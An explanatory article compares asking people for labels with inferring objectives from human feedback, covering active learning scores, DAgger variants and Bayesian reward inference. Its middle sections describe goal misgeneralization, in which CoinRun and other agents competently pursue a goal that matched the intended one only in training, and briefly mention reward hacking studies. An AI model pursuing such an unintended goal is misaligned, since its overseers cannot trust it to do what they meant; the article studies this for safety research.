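# Asking people to label unfamiliar inputs versus inferring the objective from their feedback

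## What does a learner ask of people in each approach?

Training data often fits more than one rule, and those rules give different outputs on inputs unlike any in the data. Label queries and objective inference are two ways for a machine-learning system to get help from people with this problem. A label query is a request for a person to give the correct output for one input, such as the class of a picture or sentence, or the action to take at a moment in a game. In objective inference, the system infers people's goal from what they answer, choose or do, then uses that goal to work out how to handle inputs nobody has labelled.

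### Data that fits two tasks

A classifier is trained on inputs that are each paired with a label, the correct class for that input. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, give the example of a classifier that has seen only red squares and blue circles. Suppose the red squares are labelled A and the blue circles B. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both fit every example. A blue square would be B by colour but A by shape, and more examples of red squares and blue circles can't show which is correct.

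Distribution shift is a change between the inputs a system is trained on and those it receives in use. Task ambiguity means that the training data fits more than one intended task. Photographs taken in poor light are a distribution shift, but what people want done with them is usually clear. The red squares and blue circles are ambiguous from the start, and the shift only exposes the ambiguity. Ordinary applications have less tidy cases. A classifier that learned to judge the tone of product reviews without seeing any reviews of toys may behave unpredictably in the holiday season, and one that learned to recognize camels from desert photographs may fail on a camel in the Arctic.

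Task ambiguity is also distinct from an ambiguous input. In "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", the task of finding whom "her" refers to is clear, but the sentence lacks the information needed to do it. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction and tests task ambiguity using sentences with two features that could each determine the label. For example, "The researcher is in the museum" contains both a human subject and an indoor location. Given one labelled sentence from each class and an instruction that withheld the relevant category, people scored about 50%, the level of chance, except when the hidden category was negation. On negation they scored 100%, apparently because a "not" stands out to human readers. When the data fits more than one task, a learner's own biases decide which one it learns, and those biases can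 differ between a person and a machine.

### One answer, two uses

Suppose the learner shows someone the blue square and the person answers "A".

If the learner treats the answer as one more training example, it retrains with that example included. This settles the output for blue squares but not for red circles, the one combination still unlabelled. The three labelled combinations fit the shape rule, which gives B for a red circle, but they also fit the rule "A for anything red or square", which gives A. The retrained model may well give the right output for a red circle, but that depends on how the learning algorithm extrapolates. To be sure, the learner needs to ask for another label.

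The learner can get more from the same answer by treating it as evidence about the task. It holds a list of candidate objectives, here colour and shape, and checks which of them would have led the person to answer "A". Only shape would, so the learner labels both red and green circles B without asking another question. This saving depends entirely on the list. If the person really had "red or square" in mind and the list left that rule out, the learner would now be confidently wrong about red circles. People also make mistakes. If the person errs one time in ten and the learner began with even odds, a single "A" raises the probability of the shape rule to 90%. A "B" for the red circle would then raise it to almost 99%.

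Querying for labels is known as active learning and has a long history. In the version that Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues use, the learner starts with a small labelled set and a larger pool of unlabelled inputs. It chooses inputs from the pool using an acquisition rule, a formula that scores how useful each label would be. It then gets their labels, retrains, and repeats the process until the labelling budget runs out. No one has to write down the candidate tasks.

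Objective inference draws on a much wider range of human behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat any feedback as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who tends to pick what serves their goal. If a person pushes a robot away, the robot should change what it is doing and also learn about the person's preferences in general. If a person hits the off switch in a panic, the robot should conclude that whatever it was about to do was very bad, and avoid it next time. The robot can even learn from shoes lined up neatly by the door, since somebody took the trouble to line them up.

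In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a user shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee, steering well clear of a laptop but paying little attention to how close the arm comes to a person. The robot represents the objective as a weighted sum of features such as these distances, and holds a probability distribution over the weights. The demonstrations determine the weight on distance to the laptop but leave the weight on distance to the person uncertain, so the robot shows the user two movements that differ in distance to the person and asks which is better. The answer to this comparison informs the weight, so it affects every later movement near a person. A label query would instead ask for the correct movement in this one scene.

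How much an answer reveals depends on what the person would have done had they wanted something else. Assistance games make this explicit. In the version in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a human and a robot share one reward, but only the human knows the goal that determines it. The robot revises its belief about the goal after each human action, and the revision depends on how the human would act under each possible goal, so a person who answers "A" to everything tells the learner nothing about shape.

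The two approaches overlap because a label can be evidence about an objective. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues compared their participants with an ideal learner that saw only labelled sentences. It guessed until the labels distinguished the possible tasks and made no mistakes after that, so it inferred the objective from labels alone. The best language model of 2022 outperformed the human participants but fell well short of the ideal learner. Ordinary retraining also generalizes from a label to other inputs, though without an explicit list of candidate objectives. The overlap is only partial because a comparison shows which of two movements is better, but both may be bad, so it cannot replace a label.

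### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

An agent's policy, the rule for choosing its actions in each situation, is the counterpart of a classification rule. A reward function assigns a number to what happens when the agent acts. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward, and the designers hope the resulting behaviour carries over to situations outside training.

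The standard example of how this can fail is CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching the fixed and moving obstacles, which kill it. Only the coin gives reward, and a program can generate as many different levels as training requires.

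In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and gave a reward of 10. On those levels, getting the coin and going right earn the same reward. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. *CoinRun* (2023) later found that a trained agent did only 3.63% better than one that cycled at random among rightward moves, a margin that the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain.

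This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from a loss of capability, using an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order and that trained alongside an expert who did so. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost capability and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the partner and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe the penalties. It scored far lower than it would have by standing still.

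These failures occur even though the reward is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the designers train on an objective that fails to capture what they want. In CoinRun, the agent received the reward if and only if it took the coin. A designer who inspected the reward function or the agent's training scores would have found nothing wrong.

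### Which goal an agent picks up

If training rewards two goals equally, something other than the reward must determine which one the agent pursues. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states this as a lemma. Suppose two goals have the same best policies under all training conditions but diverge sharply elsewhere, and the training method may return any agent that is capable in training. Then it may return one that pursues the wrong goal, even if all feedback was correct. The lemma shows only that this can happen. Real training methods favor some capable agents over others, and how often they produce one with the wrong goal is an empirical question.

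The problem can arise even when the two goals don't coincide perfectly. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training in which the two goals call for different behavior on a small share of levels. If the best possible return is 1, ignoring the true goal on one level in a thousand lowers the average return by at most 0.001. If training stops within 0.001 of the optimum, it can therefore end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal on every level. Shah and colleagues saw something similar in a small grid world with apples to collect, monsters to avoid and shields for protection. Agents were never rewarded for collecting shields, so training did contain evidence that shields were not the goal. But monsters were almost always present in the short training episodes, and in longer episodes the agents kept gathering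 shields after the monsters were gone.

Which goal an agent pursues seems to depend on details that its designers may not have considered. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, matching colour rather than shape, 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on twelve combinations of colour and shape in their own mazes and found that shape generally mattered more. Their study was much broader, with 108 agents and 276 pairs of test objects rather than a single pair, but it too used one network design. The conflicting results are a reason to doubt any general rule about which features such agents notice.

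Their other results are more useful for prediction. The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were mostly consistent. A single score per object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, predicted its choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Goals learned early also persisted. An agent trained on one object and then on another still favoured features of the first, even where the second stage gave no reward for them. Two agents with the same latest training can therefore behave differently on the same new input if their earlier training differed.

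*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) deliberately recreates the CoinRun situation in language models, with a spurious position cue in place of the right-hand wall. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different documents, then on identical statements of taste in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these tastes by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. It is unclear how durable such effects are. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported that stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems made a difference on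 test questions close to the stories, but no consistent difference in realistic conversations and agent tasks after further training. The results do not flatly conflict, because the later training differed. Li and colleagues trained their models on the same tastes that the documents explained, whereas OpenAI used mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

### Three objectives

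The word "objective" has three meanings in this field. The first is the objective people intend, which in CoinRun is to get the coin. "The learner's objective", without further qualification, means this one. The second is the objective the learner infers, which is the goal its evidence so far favours. A learner that only collects labels may not infer one. The third is the objective its trained policy actually pursues, which in CoinRun was to go right. For Shah and colleagues, an agent pursues an objective if its behaviour solves the task in question well, whether or not the agent wants anything.

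A further experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that a system can act against what it has learned to value. Their CoinRun agents had two trained components, a policy and a "critic" that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates rose near the end wall, and a coin had no discernible effect on them. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the policy had followed the critic, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it ran straight through in all 114 cases. A critic does not estimate what people intend, so this is only an analogy for objective inference, but a system that infers an objective can also fail to act on it.

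Suppose the agent stops in a test level after passing the coin and asks a person for help. If it asks which action is correct, the person answers "left". That corrects the policy at that moment in that level, but doesn't show whether the person cares about the coin or something else to the left. If the agent asks whether the coin or the wall matters, one answer covers every later level. But the agent will keep running right until someone retrains its policy on the inferred objective or it plans its moves directly from that objective.

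## How does a learner choose unfamiliar inputs to have labelled?

A system in use usually receives far more unfamiliar inputs than people have time to label, so a learner that relies on label queries needs a rule for choosing which inputs to have labelled. The standard rules score an input by how uncertain the learner is about it, or by how little it resembles the training data. But to settle an ambiguous task, the learner needs the label of a distinguishing input, one on which the candidate objectives call for different outputs, and the standard rules find such inputs only indirectly.

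### The active learning loop

An active learner first trains on a small labelled set, called the seed set. It then scores the inputs in its unlabelled pool by how useful they seem to label, asks people to label the highest-scoring ones, and retrains. It repeats this cycle, rescoring the pool each time because the newest labels may have made some inputs less useful to label.

A learner that requests one label at a time can use each answer to choose the next input, but it has to be retrained after every label. Most experiments compromise by requesting labels in batches. In one of their tests, Tamkin and colleagues started with 40 labelled photographs of birds and requested labels five at a time until they had 320 more.

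The natural baseline is to label inputs picked at random from the same pool, and it is surprisingly hard to beat. *Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification* (Lu, Li and Lin, 2023) compared 17 rules for choosing inputs on two-class problems and found that over half had no significant advantage over random choice. Simple uncertainty scores performed best on most datasets, though often by a small margin. On a dataset of sonar readings, random choice gave 74.6% accuracy, averaged over the whole labelling run, and the best rule gave 77.6%. A near-optimal labelling order, which the researchers could find only by looking at the test results, gave 88.4%. Uncertainty scores also did worse when one kind of model chose the inputs and another kind trained on the labels, since an input that is hard for one model to classify may be easy for the other.

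### Four scores for three photographs

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into camels, horses and cows by giving each class a probability, with p₁ the largest and p₂ the second largest.

- Least confidence is 1 − p₁. The learner asks about the input with the highest value.
- The margin is p₁ − p₂. Here the learner asks about the lowest value, where the top two classes are nearly tied.
- Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the classes. It is highest when the probability is spread evenly over all of them.
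- Ensemble disagreement requires several networks trained on the same task. One version takes the variance of each class's probability across the networks and averages it over the classes.

Here are the scores for three invented photographs. The probabilities are averages over an ensemble of two networks.

| Photograph | Camel, horse, cow | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) | Disagreement |
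|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.48, 0.42, 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 1.37 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.52, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 1.48 | 0.005 |

The disagreement column depends on what the two networks predict separately. On photograph 1, they give identical probabilities. On photograph 2, one gives 0.78, 0.12 and 0.10, and the other gives 0.18, 0.72 and 0.10. The two camel probabilities each differ from their mean by 0.3, so their variance is 0.09. The horse probabilities have the same variance and the cow probabilities have none, so the average variance is 0.06. On photograph 3, the networks give 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.42, 0.29, 0.29.

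Least confidence picks photograph 2, the margin picks photograph 1 and entropy picks photograph 3. Disagreement also picks photograph 2, but it ranks photograph 1 last because both networks make the same prediction, with camel and horse about equally likely. If the animal in photograph 1 is half hidden behind a wall, for example, the photograph is an ambiguous input, and its label would teach the learner little about other photographs.

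The choice of formula matters less in practice than this example suggests. With only two classes, the first three scores always rank inputs the same way, because each then depends only on p₁. When Tamkin and colleagues tried all three on a dataset with 182 classes, each clearly beat choosing inputs at random.

### Novel, uncertain and distinguishing inputs

A novelty score measures how far an input lies from the training data, whatever the model predicts for it, so it can differ from an uncertainty score. A classifier may be unsure about a blurred camel in the desert that resembles hundreds of training photographs, yet label a tractor that resembles none of them a horse with 99% confidence. The distinction isn't always clear, though. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses the variance across an ensemble's predictions as its novelty score, because networks trained on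 different samples of the same data should make similar predictions where data is plentiful and diverge where it is scarce.

Uncertainty and novelty scores can both miss a distinguishing input. Suppose the learner that has seen only red squares and blue circles has settled on sorting by colour. It confidently groups a blue square with the blue circles, so the blue square gets a low uncertainty score even though its label would expose the mistake. An ensemble doesn't help if all its networks sort by colour. A novelty score may be higher for a red square on striped wallpaper because the wallpaper is new, but colour and shape both put that input in class A, so its label wouldn't show which feature matters. The blue square combines a familiar colour with a familiar shape, much as a misplaced coin in CoinRun is a familiar object in a familiar-looking level. Some of the highest-scoring inputs will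 also be plain outliers, and labelling them is wasted effort.

Choosing the cut-off for a novelty score is also difficult in practice, because people deploying a system seldom have examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive. They usually set the cut-off so that the system recognizes, say, 95% of familiar inputs as familiar. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, warn that such a cut-off can let 60 to 96% of unfamiliar inputs pass as familiar.

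### What pretraining adds

Whether a learner finds distinguishing inputs by choosing those it is uncertain about seems to depend on what the model can already represent. The main evidence is a 2022 study by Tamkin and colleagues, which compared least-confidence selection with random choice on four datasets. The study used pretrained image and text models, which had learned general features from large datasets before seeing the task.

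Two of the datasets contain a rival rule that also fits most of the training data. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training pool, 95% of the birds appear against the matching background, so a model can do well by looking at the background alone. In the test, only half the backgrounds match. In Treeperson, the task is to say whether a photograph contains a person. In training, 90% of the photographs with people also show a building, and 90% of those without people show a tree. In the other two datasets, the differences between training and test data are less tidy. The iWildCam task is to identify the species in pictures from wildlife cameras, and the test uses new camera locations. The Amazon task is to predict the star rating that goes with a product review, and the test uses new reviewers.

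To match the final accuracy of random choice, the pretrained models needed 5 times fewer labels on Waterbirds, 1.8 times fewer on iWildCam, 1.6 times fewer on Treeperson and 1.3 times fewer on Amazon. With the same number of labels, they gained 11, 9, 2 and 1 percentage points of accuracy respectively. The Waterbirds gain came mainly from mismatched pictures, such as a landbird over water, where accuracy rose by 25 points. The learner had requested far more labels for these pictures than their share of the pool would suggest, although it had been given no indication that backgrounds mattered. Presumably a network that represents both the bird and the background is less confident about a duck in a forest because the two features indicate different labels. The inputs the model was uncertain about were therefore largely those that could show whether the label depended on the bird or the background.

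A further test supports this reading. The researchers varied the share of pictures with matching backgrounds from 50% to 95%, and the advantage over random choice grew as mismatched pictures became rarer.

Without pretraining, networks gained nothing from choosing which inputs to have labelled and sometimes did worse than with random choice, even after the researchers tried a range of training settings. On Waterbirds, the network without pretraining chose too many pictures with water in them, whichever bird they showed. The amount of pretraining data also seemed to matter. A network pretrained on a smaller image collection did not beat random choice on iWildCam, while a deeper network did no better than a shallower one pretrained on the same images.

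Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the relevant features linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of the network's internal values can tell them apart. To check, they trained linear classifiers to recognize the four combinations of bird and background from a late layer of each network. The classifiers averaged 40% accuracy on the pretrained network and 31% on the untrained one; guessing would give 25%. The difference is real but modest, and it doesn't show that separability caused the better choices. A network whose pretraining had little to do with the task also gained nothing. On slides of tumour tissue and on satellite images, choosing by uncertainty did about as well as choosing at random, or worse.

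Developers normally decide when to stop training by checking accuracy on a separate labelled set, but those labels also cost money. The researchers instead stopped when the training loss, the error the training algorithm minimizes, had fallen to 0.1% of its starting value. In a small Waterbirds trial with 32 seed labels and 64 more requested one at a time, this worked at least as well as using a separate set. Uncertainty selection reached 85.6% accuracy in that trial, compared with 69.9% for random selection.

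These models are tiny by current standards, so the exact ratios may not hold for newer ones. Any learner, whatever its size, can only ask about inputs in its pool. One in twenty Waterbirds pictures showed a bird against the wrong background. Without those pictures, no acquisition rule could have obtained a label that distinguished the bird from the background. The CoinRun training levels contain no such distinguishing examples, because the coin is always at the right-hand end.

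### Labels for noisy and foreign images

Pools gathered in the field also contain inputs that belong to no class. A classifier of animals and vehicles should still label a grainy picture of a cat as a cat, but it should reject a picture of a house number. In *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, Bai, Du and colleagues (2025) built a pool of this kind around CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Half of the pool consisted of photographs with added noise, a tenth came from an unrelated collection, and the rest were ordinary. For each selected image, the annotator gives one of the ten classes or says that none applies. The answers train both the classifier and a detector for images that belong to no class.

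Their acquisition rule uses gradients. The gradient for an image describes how training would change the network's weights if the network's own prediction were the correct label. The rule subtracts the average gradient over the labelled photographs and measures how far the remainder extends along v, the direction in which the pool's gradients vary most:

τ(x) = ⟨∇ℓ(x, ŷ) − ḡ, v⟩²

Here ŷ is the predicted label, ℓ is the loss, ḡ is the average gradient and the angle brackets denote a dot product. Ordinary photographs should score near zero. The learner requests labels for the highest-scoring inputs.

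With surface textures as the foreign images and 1,000 labels, the classifier reached 90.3% accuracy on noisy photographs, and the detector missed 4.9% of the textures. Choosing the same number of images at random gave 89.2% accuracy and missed 9.5%. Ordinary training on the labelled photographs gave 75.1% accuracy. SCONE, a leading earlier method that used the same kind of pool without human labels, gave 85.6% and missed 37.2% of the textures. Most of the improvement therefore came from having human labels at all, while choosing them well added about one point of accuracy and cut the detector's misses by about half. The plain margin score tied with the gradient score on accuracy, while the energy score, a common measure of novelty, did worse than random choice on both accuracy and detection. With only 100 labels, accuracy was already 86.6%, but the detector missed 22.2% of the textures.

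Labelling the most novel inputs first can concentrate the labels on one kind of input, as Bai, Zhang and Nowak found in *AHA* (2024). Textures made up 30% of their pool. When they labelled the 500 images with the highest novelty scores, 413 were textures and only 87 were noisy photographs, so the classifier learned little about noise.

Their method looks instead for the crossover, the novelty score at which images from known classes and foreign images are equally common. Because the two groups overlap, a single label can mislead, so the learner can't rely on ordinary binary search, which would halve the range with each label. The algorithm instead keeps a range that contains the crossover with high probability, labels a random image from within it, and narrows the range as evidence accumulates. It estimates the crossover as the score μ at which known-class labels outnumber foreign labels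 by the largest margin, counting only images that score at or below μ. The search uses half the labelling budget, and the learner uses the other half on images just either side of the estimate.

From the same pool, AHA chose 500 images to label: 219 noisy photographs, 264 textures and 17 ordinary photographs. Accuracy on noisy photographs was 88.8%, compared with 85.4% from labelling the most novel images, and the detector let through 4.7% of textures instead of 8.5%. AHA's advantage in accuracy was 5.3 points with 100 labels but only 0.6 with 2,000.

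The more even mix of images was the better selection both here and in the gradient-score experiments, although the two results seem to conflict. In the gradient-score experiments, labelling the top-scoring images worked better than labelling images near the edge of the familiar range. The top 100 happened to contain 57 noisy and 43 foreign images, whereas the images near the edge included only 6 foreign ones. Which images give the more even mix depends on the score and the pool.

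Both experiments appear to have used the datasets' existing labels rather than recruiting annotators, so they leave out human error. They also test distribution shift more than task ambiguity, so a good result on noisy images is weaker evidence about rival rules than the Waterbirds result.

### Asking for the right action

An agent has no fixed pool of inputs, because its actions determine which situations it meets. Suppose a robot learns to drive by imitating recordings of a person. Each small error takes it somewhere the person never went, where the recordings don't show what to do, and further errors follow. In DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, the learner acts, an expert gives the right action for every state it visits, and the learner retrains on the old and new data together and tries again. The learner thus learns to match the expert more closely in the states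 it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.

Labelling every state takes a lot of time. People also find it unnatural, because they must judge odd situations they would never have got into, without being in control. Later methods let the robot decide when to hand over control. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes one called SafeDAgger, which trains a classifier to predict where the robot's action would differ from the person's by more than a set amount, and requests help there. But SafeDAgger can pass control back and forth constantly. If each switch takes L units of time, ten interventions of two actions each take 20L + 20 units, whereas two interventions of ten actions each take 4L + 20. LazyDAgger therefore keeps the person in control until the robot's proposed actions closely match the person's. In three simulated tasks it performed as well as DAgger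 with 88% fewer supervisor actions, and it switched control 60% less often than SafeDAgger. The supervisor in those simulations was a trained program, so the results don't measure human patience.

ThriftyDAgger adds risk to novelty as a reason to ask for help. A robot threading a ring over a peg has been near the peg many times, so the situation isn't novel, but a slight error there ruins the attempt. The robot estimates Q, the probability that it will complete the task from its present state, discounted for delay, and its risk is 1 − Q. It requests help if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. The user sets only a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and each threshold is then set so that 1% of previously visited states exceeded it. The robot regains control only when its proposed actions are close to the person's and its risk is below the median.

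In a simulated version of the ring task, robots trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when the supervisor decided when to step in, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Leaving out either novelty or risk reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. With help available after training, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts. The method reduced interruptions but not the supervisor's work. During training, the supervisor stepped in less than once per successful attempt on average, but took about 44 actions, compared with 20 when the supervisor chose when to step in.

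Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the players found 33 pairs, compared with 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs for LazyDAgger. On a physical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, the trained policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help. Asking for less help is not always better, because withholding necessary assistance can undermine safety or the task itself (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*).

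The risk score may be unreliable when the success signal it is learned from fits more than one goal. These tasks don't test that weakness, since the signal in the ring task leaves little doubt about the goal. In CoinRun, the agent's estimate of future reward tracked the end wall and ignored the coin. A risk score trained on those same levels could well fall as the agent ran past a misplaced coin, so it would not prompt the agent to ask.

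### Choosing which answers to buy for a language model

Language models now learn mathematics by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem and earns reward for those whose final answer matches a reference answer, which someone has to supply. Treating the model's most common answer as correct avoids this work, but Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that it improves the model for a while and then makes it much worse. Wrong majority answers earn reward, so the model produces them more often, and the majority becomes even less reliable.

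The CARE method obtains reference answers for 20% of the problems. For each solution, the training algorithm computes an advantage, which is the solution's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. CARE values a reference answer by how much it would change this training signal, measured as the distance between the list of advantages it would produce and the list the majority answer produces.

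Suppose the model writes eight solutions, of which five end in 12 and three in 15. The majority vote gives each 12 an advantage of 0.77 and each 15 an advantage of −1.29. If the correct answer is 15, scoring against it reverses every sign, and the distance between the two sets of advantages is 5.66. If the correct answer is 20, no solution earns reward, so all the true advantages are zero and the distance is 2.83. A label in that case would only remove a misleading signal. If the correct answer is 12, the distance is zero and a label would change nothing.

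The learner can't compute this value before it has the answer, so CARE trains two small classifiers to predict it from features such as the spread of answers, the length of the solutions and the model's internal activations. The first estimates whether the majority answer is reliable, and CARE trains on the majority answers it rates most reliable without requesting labels. The second estimates how much a correction would change the training signal for each remaining problem. CARE requests answers for the problems with the highest estimates and drops the rest from training.

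A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 43.6% over six mathematics tests when CARE chose 20% of the problems to receive reference answers, and 44.6% when every problem had one. Choosing the 20% at random gave 35.5%, and choosing by the entropy of the model's answers gave 36.9%, hardly better than the 36.5% with no reference answers. On two smaller models, entropy did slightly worse than random choice. A likely reason is that entropy selects problems on which the model's answers are scattered and misses those on which most answers agree but are wrong, which do more damage.

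CARE's lead comes only partly from choosing better labels. The rival methods also trained on every remaining majority answer, right or wrong, and they improved when Wang and colleagues removed those answers, though CARE still beat most of them. But the selection does contribute, because CARE performed worse when the researchers changed only that step and requested labels for a random sample of the doubtful problems. The goal in this experiment, a correct final answer, was already known, and the labels corrected the model's answers to particular problems rather than teaching it what people wanted.

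## How is an objective inferred from human feedback?

Objective inference starts with a set of candidate reward functions, a probability for each, and a model of how a person would answer if a given candidate were the true goal. After each answer, the learner updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. It then uses the updated probabilities to plan its behaviour, or its designers use them to train a policy.

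### From answers to beliefs

The usual model of the person allows for mistakes, especially when the options are close. Jeon and colleagues write the probability that a person with reward function r chooses option c as

P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum covers all the options. The coefficient β stands for the person's reliability. At zero, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person almost always picks the best option, and each answer rules out every candidate that disagrees with it.

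A comparison has only two options, A and B. With β equal to 1, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

R(A) is the total reward for behaviour A. How likely a person is to pick one behaviour over another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. A reward difference of 2 means the person picks the better option 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 350 Elo points.

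Take CoinRun with two candidate objectives, "coin" and "right wall", each with a prior probability of 0.5. Each pays 2 for reaching its own target and nothing for the other. (*CoinRun* defines both rewards as paying 1, which gives the same figures if β is 2.) A person watches two clips from a level with a misplaced coin. In the first, the agent takes the coin, which ends the level. In the second, it reaches the wall without the coin. If the goal is the coin, the person picks the first clip with probability 0.88, and if the goal is the wall, with probability 0.12. The person picks the first clip, so

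P(coin | answer) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

A second answer for the coin raises the probability to about 0.98. If the second answer had favoured the wall, the two answers would have cancelled out and the probability would have returned to 0.5.

Now suppose both clips come from a training level, where the coin is next to the wall. In one clip the agent reaches the coin and the wall, and in the other it falls into lava on the way. Under both candidate objectives, the person prefers the first clip with probability 0.88, so the belief stays at 0.5 no matter how many such comparisons the person answers.

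The model of the person also limits how much can be inferred from one answer. Christiano and colleagues assume a constant 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is much better. Under that assumption, a single comparison can raise a belief from 0.5 to at most 0.95.

The simplest way to act on a belief is to maximize expected reward, which amounts to planning with the average of the candidate reward functions. After one answer favoring the coin, the expected reward is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 for the coin and 0.24 for the wall, so the agent heads for the coin. Retraining a policy on the original levels could produce the same failure even with the correct reward, so training on the inferred reward has to include levels with misplaced coins.

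### Demonstrations, ratings and comparisons

The learner can apply the same update to other kinds of feedback once it has a model of the options the person was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a small grid to reach a goal, with a rug in the way. If the robot shows someone two paths to the goal and the person prefers the one that avoids the rug, the robot can rule out reward functions that favour crossing the rug. It learns nothing about the goal, since both paths end there. A demonstration is a choice from all the paths the person could have taken, including those that never reach the goal, so the robot learns about both the rug and the goal if the person walks around the rug to the goal.

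A demonstration therefore carries more information than a comparison, but it may be less accurate. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) note that people find it hard to steer a robot arm with many joints through a clumsy interface. People also may not want a machine to behave as they do. Earlier research found, for example, that people want autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they themselves drive. To answer a comparison, a person only has to recognize the better behaviour, but the answer gives at most one bit of information.

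Palan and colleagues combine demonstrations with comparisons. Demonstrations first narrow the belief to a rough region of possible reward functions, and comparisons then refine it. Their robot also keeps the demonstration as an option in later questions, so the person always has at least one sensible movement to choose. Jeon and colleagues let a simulated learner select the kind of feedback with the most expected information, and it also selected demonstrations first and comparisons later. The order may depend on the person, though. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report a finding that demonstrations are more informative when people are highly reliable, and comparisons when they are less so.

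Unlike a comparison, a rating of a single behaviour has no built-in reference point, so the person has to keep a consistent scale in mind. This can make ratings less precise than they look. People also tend to reward and punish relative to what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues treat a reward as a sign that the robot did at least as well as expected, and a punishment as a sign that it did worse. A learner that took ratings literally could go wrong when expectations rise, since a person may punish a skilled robot for behaviour they would have praised in a beginner.

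### The designer's reward function as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that even a reward function written by a designer needs interpretation, because designers have particular situations in mind when they write one. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward function on maps with dirt and grass, and it works. But it doesn't account for lava, which the designer never considered. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

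Inverse reward design treats the written reward function as an observation about the true one. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

The training maps contain no lava, so a true reward that heavily penalizes lava explains the designer's choice just as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, but becomes more certain about dirt and grass.

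Calculating this exactly takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out the behaviour that each reward function the designer might have written would produce. In one of the approximations Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it. A larger β has the same effect as more demonstrations.

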